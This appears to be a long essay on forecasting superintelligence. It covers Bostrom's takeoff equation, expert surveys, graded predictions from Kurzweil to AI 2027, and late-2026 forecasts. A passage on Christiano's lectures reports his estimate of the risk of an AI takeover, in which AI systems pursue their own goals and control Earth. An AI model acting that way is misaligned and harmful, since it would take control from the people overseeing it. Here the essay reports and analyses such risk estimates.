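Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so a high value means that a given effort achieves little. In symbols, with *I* for intelligence, *O* for optimization power and *R* for recalcitrance:

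d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Suppose that the system does all its own design work and that its effort is proportional to its intelligence, so *O* = *cI*, where *c* is a constant. If recalcitrance stays at a constant value *k*, then

d*I*/d*t* = (*c*/*k*)*I*

Intelligence grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth.

Now suppose that each improvement makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. Then *R* = *k*/*I*, and

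d*I*/d*t* = (*c*/*k*)*I*²

This is hyperbolic growth. If intelligence starts at *I*₀, the solution is *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *t*/*T*), where *T* = *k*/(*cI*₀), and the formula goes to infinity as *t* approaches *T*. The exponent *r* in the growth equation from the first section is 2 here, compared with 1 for exponential growth.

Recalcitrance could also rise, because engineers tend to make the easiest improvements first. If it doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and intelligence grows linearly. Ord gives an intermediate case, *r* = 1/2, in which growth is quadratic and, in Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence. The table compares the three simpler cases, with constants chosen so that intelligence starts at 1 and first doubles after one year.

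| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 2 | 2.9 | 11 |
| Stays the same | 2 | 3.7 | 1,024 |
| Halves | 2 | 20 | No value: the formula reaches infinity at year 2 |

The equation alone cannot show which row is right. Bostrom points out that anyone who knows the effort and the resulting rate of improvement can calculate the recalcitrance. The equation therefore fits any history of progress, and it yields a forecast only when combined with a claim about how recalcitrance will change. Researchers have since tried to estimate a similar quantity from data on AI research.

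Before that, somebody has to choose a unit of intelligence. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of this chapter, asks whether a computer is twice as intelligent if it calculates twice as many square roots in the same time, or if it can predict the weather some days further ahead. The choice changes the shape of the curve. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, so two people using different scales could disagree about whether the same machine's progress was accelerating. A quantity that became infinite would also be infinite on a logarithmic scale, but a score on a test with a maximum of 100% could not be.

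Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its terms. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, defends Bostrom against the charge that he treats intelligence as a well-defined quantity. One of Bostrom's worked examples reaches infinity after 18 months, but he adds that its assumptions would fail near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner, and that his equations are "intended for illustration only".

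### Why he expected a fast or moderate takeoff

The equation does not determine the speed, so Bostrom has to argue separately that effort will be high and recalcitrance low. He expects effort to grow because success attracts money and researchers. Eventually the system may pass what he calls the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than people do.

On recalcitrance, Bostrom suggests that large gains, which he calls overhangs, might already be available when a machine reaches human level. If the software needs little hardware, its owners could immediately run vast numbers of copies. A machine that has just learned to read with understanding could read the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

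Some of the reading group's members thought this argument was weak. One asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Another replied that there might be a sudden jump in the ability to use such material, but conceded that this jump would need explaining. A separate comment described the overhangs as one-off gains that had probably been "used up already", and noted that Bostrom gives no figure for the crossover or for how much the effort would have to grow.

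Language models support the objection about reading. Companies train them on a large part of the internet's text from the start, so the gain from reading comes before the models reach human level. The hardware argument holds up better. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can run a great many copies at once.

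### The survey and Bostrom's own dates

For expert opinion on dates, the book uses a survey that Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, later published in full. They questioned four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

- people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford
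- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
- the 100 most cited living authors in AI

Müller and Bostrom asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The later AI Impacts surveys use the same name for a much harder milestone, in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of reaching their milestone, and within 30 years. The table gives the median answers.

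| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
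| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The overall median date of 2040 depends heavily on who replied. People from the artificial general intelligence conferences supplied 42% of the answers and were the most optimistic group, while the medians of the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. The medians also exclude anyone who answered "never". Twenty-eight people gave that answer for the 90% date, and including them would have made that median later.

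People who thought the subject misguided may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who had not replied and got three answers. These gave no sign that the majority who did not reply expected later dates, but three answers are too few to show much either way.

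Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts think superintelligence is "likely to come in a few decades". This goes further than the answers of the most cited researchers. Their median answers imply roughly a one in four chance that human-level AI arrives by 2050 and superintelligence follows within 30 years. This estimate leaves out cases where human-level AI comes after 2050 and superintelligence follows quickly, and the survey does not show how much they would add.

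Bostrom thought the respondents were too sure that human-level AI would arrive this century, and that a 10% chance of still not having it by 2075, or even 2100, was too low. But he gave a higher probability than they did to superintelligence following soon afterwards. He concluded from the evidence that there was a "fairly sizeable chance" of human-level AI by mid-century and some chance of its coming much sooner or much later. When he and colleagues later wrote about governing superintelligence, they assumed it could arrive this century and did not claim to have shown that this was plausible.

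## How have earlier predictions fared?

Bostrom did not commit to a particular year, so no date has yet proved him wrong. Three others did give dates, and none of their predictions came true in time. According to Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Alan Turing expected machines to pass his conversation test 30% of the time by 2000. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Good thought people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

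Vinge is harder to score. His thirty years ran out in 2023 without greater-than-human intelligence, but his outer limit of 2030 is still open.

Heads of AI companies have named much nearer dates, often in words that are difficult to prove wrong. Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said AI at or above the human level "could come as early as 2026". Because he said only "could", the statement will still be true if 2026 ends without such AI. Amodei made a firmer forecast in January 2025, which Glenn Lockwood includes in a list of such forecasts. He said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things "is most likely to happen in 2026-2027", so the forecast period runs to the end of 2027. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is early 2030,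 and three thousand is late 2032.

The deadline for Musk's forecast has passed. Lockwood cites a 2024 CNBC headline in which Musk predicts "smarter-than-humans AI in 2 years". Musk could count this as a success, because he announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived. But if "smarter than humans" means better at nearly everything, the forecast was wrong, for the reasons LeCun gave.

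### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil made enough dated predictions for people to calculate how often he was right. In a 1999 book he described the years 2009 and 2019 in detail. He later graded his own predictions for 2009, counting 102 of 108 as correct in one tally and 127 of 147 in another.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Nine volunteers worked for him directly, and others took part through Youtopia, a website that awarded points for good works. He repeated the exercise for 2019, and the results are in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

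| Year predicted | Who graded | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% or 94% | None listed | 14% or 6% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | Volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Differences in counting explain some of the gap for 2009, but they cannot explain most of it. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, and wondered why they were counted separately. If several predictions depend on one that fails, Kurzweil may count one miss where the volunteers count several. Even so, Kurzweil's longer tally leaves 20 predictions that he did not call correct. Splitting its 147 items into 172 adds 25, and even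 if all of those were false, the total would be 45, or about a quarter. The nine volunteers marked nearly half as false.

The rest is a matter of wording and facts. People commenting on the results noticed that Kurzweil seems to call a technology common once it is on sale, however few people own it. They also suggested that he overestimates how widespread new products are, and that the volunteers may not have heard of the newest ones. It also matters how slightly late predictions are judged. Kurzweil had said solar power would become competitive around 2010. One defender pointed out that it did so in Spain in 2012, and thought it unfair to call the prediction wrong.

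The volunteers' percentages don't measure skill very well either. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told them to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. It also told them to be strict about dates, so a pandemic predicted for 2018 would be false or weakly false, while one predicted for "around 2018" could pass. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, but admitted he had no decent way to work out what chance would give. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. That seems fair for the 2009 predictions and a little generous for the 2019 ones.

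One commenter observed that Kurzweil predicted software better than hardware. Carbon nanotube chips never arrived, but speech recognition and machine translation in ordinary conversation did, some of it only just by the date he predicted. This is a problem for his AI dates, which rest on a forecast about hardware.

That forecast has also run late, by an amount that depends on what counts as a calculation. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) checked his prediction that a device costing about $6,000 would perform 2 × 10^16 calculations per second that year. An Apple workstation costing over $10,000 performed 1.1 × 10^13, less than a thousandth as many. A graphics card is a fairer test, because an Apple workstation is an expensive way to buy calculations. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5080 in January 2025 at $999, not including the rest of the computer. In Kurzweil's 2001 model,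 $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2023.

| Precision of the numbers | RTX 5080, calculations per second | Shortfall from Kurzweil's figure | When $1,000 would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, usual in graphics | About 5.6 × 10^13 | About 360 times | About 2036 |
| 4 bits, enough to run many AI models | About 1.8 × 10^15 | About 11 times | About 2029 |

The 4-bit figure is Nvidia's most favourable and assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. The last column uses Kurzweil's 2024 doubling time of sixteen months. Nobody knows how many bits a calculation in the brain corresponds to, so the forecast is between 6 and 13 years late. That error is small for a trend that covers many orders of magnitude, but large for predicting the year.

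### Always about twenty years away

Kurzweil at least calculated his dates. To see how other people arrived at theirs, Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had gathered from the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions included a date for when AI would match human abilities.

Armstrong turned each of these into a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median when several experts had answered. If someone had predicted only partial AI or only superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. This took some judgement, since "within thirty years" could mean a range or a deadline.

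The predictions differed widely, often by fifty years. Yet 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper labels as expert put AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of writing, as did 13 of the 33 others. One explanation for this clustering is that twenty years is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check during that person's career. The data did not support a rival theory, that people expect AI just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

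Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts did no better than anyone else, is unreliable. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the published data did not identify who was an expert. The column they had read that way recorded how each person reached a date, for instance by a model or by appeal to expert authority, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread it. The bunching of predictions does not depend on that column, since 34 of all 95 fall in the same ten-year window. But that is only about a third, and Armstrong and Sotala themselves call it weak evidence.

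There are better reasons to doubt the experts. Armstrong and Sotala point out that people become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts the first human-level AI gets such feedback. Many of the predictions also had little support. Their paper lists a 1962 forecast by Good and one of Armstrong's own among those based only on their authors' feelings.

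The paper also compares these predictions with 15 that had already failed, and the failed ones cluster around the same number of years ahead. But a set of predictions whose dates have passed is bound to make forecasters look hasty, because it leaves out longer forecasts that are not yet due. Someone who said in 1970 that human-level AI was eighty years away, for example, cannot have failed yet. No prediction can prove too late until human-level AI exists, so finding forecasts that were too cautious requires looking at smaller milestones that AI systems have already passed.

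### Forecasts that were too slow

In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions about the following eighteen months by AI researchers, company heads, himself and "superforecasters", the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events. Many of the forecasts come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

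| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
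| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most of the panel expected less of AI on the two tests than Todd did, so their forecasts were even further off. According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The institute has also concluded that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Company heads were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. What they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

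The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, and doing so could take years, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict such a result in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

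Armstrong and Sotala had warned about this kind of event. They thought people are fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning results that come from steady work and money, and bad at predicting insight. As an example of insight, they said that mathematicians hardly try to predict when the Riemann hypothesis will be proved.

Todd gives two reasons for his own caution. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether this would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When scores double at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but it looks negligible.

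His scoring is limited because he chose what to include, and because AI companies can most easily target tests with numerical scores. Forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They also overestimated AI's progress on at least one test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which people expected AI to reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by the end of 2025. It reached 81%. The same people predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies actually earned.

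AI is hard to predict even a year ahead. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts since 2018. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

### How AI 2027 has done

The most closely watched forecast of a singularity-like event is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its systems take over coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. AI 2027 presented this as the most likely single course of events, which can differ from a median forecast, the date considered equally likely to prove too early or too late. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for automated coding was 2030.

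The authors grade the scenario by its pace. If it has a change taking ten months and the change really takes twenty, the pace is 0.5. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace in February at about 65%. Here are some of the entries:

- AI 2027 had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best system scored 74.5%.
- OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
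- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- AI sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the authors now think that it was giving less help at the start than they had assumed.

The 65% depends on the averaging method. Weighting all the predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but nearly half of them concern computing power, so the 65% comes from averaging by category instead. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace in the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the published chart, because the chart contained an error.

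By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the estimated pace to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the rise may be because they dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also listed predictions that had failed. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and a survey showed no growth in public attention to AI. But Todd notes that AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It predicted yearly revenue of $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a yearly rate of about $65 billion.

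The comparison changed again in November, after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. This large reversal depends on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate.

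In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he thinks AI 2027 predicts far too much speed in the areas that matter. He argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than the scenario assumed, and that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. Both sides may have the facts right, because revenue and test scores can exceed a scenario's predictions while the work people can hand over to AI falls short of them.

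In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, wrote a forecast of the years up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". The blogger who wrote that also helped to write AI 2027, so the praise isn't independent.

An older and more elaborate forecast, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, was too cautious. She estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when companies could afford it. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, her rate would make training about 4 times as efficient, while the real rate would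 make it about 240 times as efficient. She based the 30% figure mainly on a single paper about an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements.

### What a poor record shows

Forecasts of a machine that can do everything, and of household technology of the kind Kurzweil described, have set dates that were too early. Recent forecasts of AI's test scores, revenue and progress in mathematics have set dates that were too late. No single correction, such as adding ten years to every forecast, would fix both errors. Someone who had learned only from Simon's premature forecasts would have been badly wrong about mathematics in 2026.

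*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) concludes from five famous cases that experts are overconfident and that all kinds of predictions need more uncertainty. More uncertainty means a wider range of dates, which can extend earlier as well as later. If forecasters have said "twenty years" in every decade since the 1950s, the same forecast today is very little evidence of when the predicted machine will come, but their record doesn't show that it is far off.

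In an invented example, Ann says at the start of 2021 that superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years. Ben spreads his expectations evenly over 200 years, at 0.5% a year. A listener who trusts them equally puts the chance for any one of the first ten years at 5.25%. Six years then pass without superintelligence. Ann had given that outcome a 40% chance and Ben 97%, so the listener should now trust Ben more, by about 71% to 29%. But Ann now gives each of the four years from 2027 to 2030 a 25% chance. The listener's estimate for 2027 is therefore 7.7%, up from 5.25% for 2021, even though the listener trusts Ann less than before.

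## When do forecasters now expect superintelligence?

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their forecasts for superintelligence much earlier, some to 2027, while others with the same evidence hardly changed theirs. Here again, they disagree partly because they are forecasting different events.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, splits the road to superintelligence into steps:

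- An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

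On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues said they all now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows development much. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Both milestones fall somewhat short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The superhuman AI researcher only has to be good at AI research. Its definition also leaves out that a real company would keep its best people and give them the AI, so a company could pass the test and still get more done with human researchers than without them. Top-expert-dominating AI comes closer, but it doesn't have to beat the experts by a large margin.

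Three of these forecasters gave later dates in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assuming that companies would go as fast as is technically feasible. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Each gave it a 10% chance of arriving by some point in the first half of 2027, but their 90% dates were in 2030, 2050 and 2070. The superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, because coding is only one part of AI research, and even Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later, all three expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

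The group's dates had already moved before that, first later and then earlier. Its December 2025 model put automated coding at May 2031 and superintelligence at July 2034. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese editor 一色 (2026), described this as a delay of about four years. Some of that delay came from comparing a most likely year, 2027, with a median, since *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports medians somewhat later than 2027. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

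A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading of AI 2027 had asked whether its dates could shift suddenly, and in November they did. Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes, but a date that has moved back and forth by years can easily do so again.

### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. Speaking for himself in the interview *Paul Christiano*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development stays on its current course and nobody slows it. He meant AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. In an earlier interview with Patel,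 he had put the chance of very powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

Christiano's one-in-three estimate is conditional on no slowdown, but he thinks it "pretty likely" that people will need to slow the process in some way, so his unconditional estimate must be lower. For example, a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out superintelligence within the year would reduce one in three to one in five.

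The same month, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control Earth as humans do today. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures in Toronto, likened the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He added that he had no quantitative model or set of similar past events to go by, so any number was somebody's subjective opinion.

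The press ran these figures together. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosted the lectures, said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than them within ten years, and that it was terrifying to hear Christiano talk of 18 months. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) headlined this as Hinton's "18-Month Warning", though the figure was Christiano's. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano told the audience there was a material risk of takeover within six to 18 months. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported the same lectures as a warning about the next three years. Christiano did speak of a high risk within three years, but saying that something could happen by a date is a much weaker claim than forecasting that it will.

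### The open forecasts side by side

Patel has also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI has advanced so fast on tasks with checkable answers that it could match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. Automated research would then fit so much progress into one year that AI would overtake experts in every other field soon afterwards.

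Dario Amodei of Anthropic talks about a "country of geniuses in a data center". According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's remaining doubt is about work whose results are hard to verify. He expects AI to do everything that can be verified, even if it never masters the rest.

Alexandr Wang of Meta gives no date. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), he reasons from the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He argues that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than that problem, so the models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate it. The remaining gaps, he says, are specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experiments. However, those may well be the slow parts, and mathematicians are still checking the proof.

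Three other forecasters give more cautious numbers. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, set out his views in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the new forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The AI researcher Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

| Forecaster | When stated | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
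|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | None stated separately |
| Christiano, to Patel | 16 November 2026 | Much better than humans at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year | Current course, no slowing |
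| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Kokotajlo, to Patel | 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yields AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | None stated |
| Erdil, to Patel | 27 November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
| Erdil, to Patel | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
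| Patel | 13 November 2026 | At least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | None stated |
| Sam Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly in "a few thousand days", about 2030 to 2032 | None stated |
| Amodei, in Mowshowitz | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years, possibly within a few | None stated |
| Hinton, in Freedom Bunker | November 2026 | AI smarter than people | "Might" come within ten years | None stated |
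| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated |
| Wang, in Raj | November 2026 | Vastly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field | "Likely", no date | None stated |

Kokotajlo and Erdil are the only pair who give different probabilities for the same event by the same date, and their estimates are closer than they look. Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so a single piece of evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would raise his estimate to 50%. Both told Patel that the difference was not huge and that the world needs a plan in either case.

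Alexander's forecast spans a wide range around 2034, with a quarter of the probability on dates up to 2027 and another quarter on dates after 2045. Once AI is able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, he gives only an even chance that it will actually be doing half of them within ten years, because companies have to release it, regulators have to allow it and employers have to adapt it to each job.

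Mowshowitz lists several other things people mean by "timelines", including a visible AI takeover and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Someone worried about the point of no return could reasonably use an earlier date than someone waiting for a machine that outperforms every expert.

### How people arrive at a date

Some forecasters extend a trend. The August update has a simple example. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so that *u* = 1 means no help at all. The authors assume that *u* − 1 doubles every *D* months, and that an Automated Coder arrives when *u* reaches some value *u*\*:

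months to go = *D* × log₂((*u*\* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were *u* = 2, *u*\* = 20 and *D* = 5. Reaching 20 then takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take 21 months from August 2026, which gives a date of May 2028. The starting value has a fairly small effect on this date. METR measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thinks this estimate is too low. Starting from 1.2 delays the date by only a year, while a doubling time of ten months instead of five delays it by almost two years.

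The usual error in this method is to treat a recent pace as constant, and here the pace itself is uncertain and rests on a good deal of judgement. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. This was corrected to three and a half months because one model was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

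A fuller model also accounts for AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's November report on Anthropic that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. They kept only the simulated histories from their model that matched this figure, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. But in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. An outcome that improbable means the model may well be wrong, and the histories they kept are its most extreme ones. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach a firm conclusion about where the model went wrong. When they also required the histories to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median moved later.

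Their simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods use METR's report, Anthropic's figures or surveys of Anthropic's staff, so one error in the company's data could shift several dates together, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. The authors published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

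Surveys reduce the influence of any one enthusiast, but many people never reply, as Müller and Bostrom found, and the dates people give shift with the wording of the question. Surveys are also slow to appear. Müller and Bostrom took about three years to publish theirs in full, and even a few months' delay is a drawback when forecasters change their minds as quickly as some did in November. Todd's scoring showed that large panels have recently been too cautious.

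Christiano relies on plain judgement, which can take in evidence that fits no formula, such as a sudden run of mathematical results. But nobody else can check the steps, and people who forecast this way often listen to one another. Hinton was repeating Christiano. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, for helping him with significant parts of his essay. Mother Jones points out that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. A reader who counts their forecasts as independent confirmations will be too confident, though these connections don't make the forecasts wrong.

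### Why November moved some people and not others

Christiano said two developments had changed his mind within two months, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They were how well AI systems now do research in mathematics and computer science, and METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's faster progress. Lifland and colleagues call that report the biggest single influence on their update.

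Christiano argued in his second lecture that AI had brought more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if AI sped up machine learning research in the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, but weighed this against the money and attention that AI companies devote to automating it. The analogy is reasonable but imperfect, because a mathematician can check a proof without running anything, whereas a new training method may need an expensive training run before anyone knows whether it works.

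Mowshowitz changed his forecast less because he had already expected METR's result. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months, and he thinks anyone who believed them should have predicted roughly what METR found. In his view, many people were making an update they should have made earlier, and some overshot by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He adds that when growth is exponential, a small change in the acceleration can shift the date a lot.

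Others doubt the evidence. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, on the grounds that publishing it would help competitors. About two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI released richer data about its own research and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. Lifland and colleagues, Christiano, and Patel had all published before OpenAI released this data. In the debate that Patel released on 27 November, Kokotajlo still expected superintelligence in 2027.

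Another reason to leave a forecast unchanged is that, as Alexander points out, nobody knows how research behaves when there is far more talent than computing power. Neither company's data can settle this. Progress "could fizzle out completely" for lack of computers, or it could speed up sharply. Someone who expects it to fizzle out can accept everything in METR's report and still forecast a late date.

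### The case for later dates

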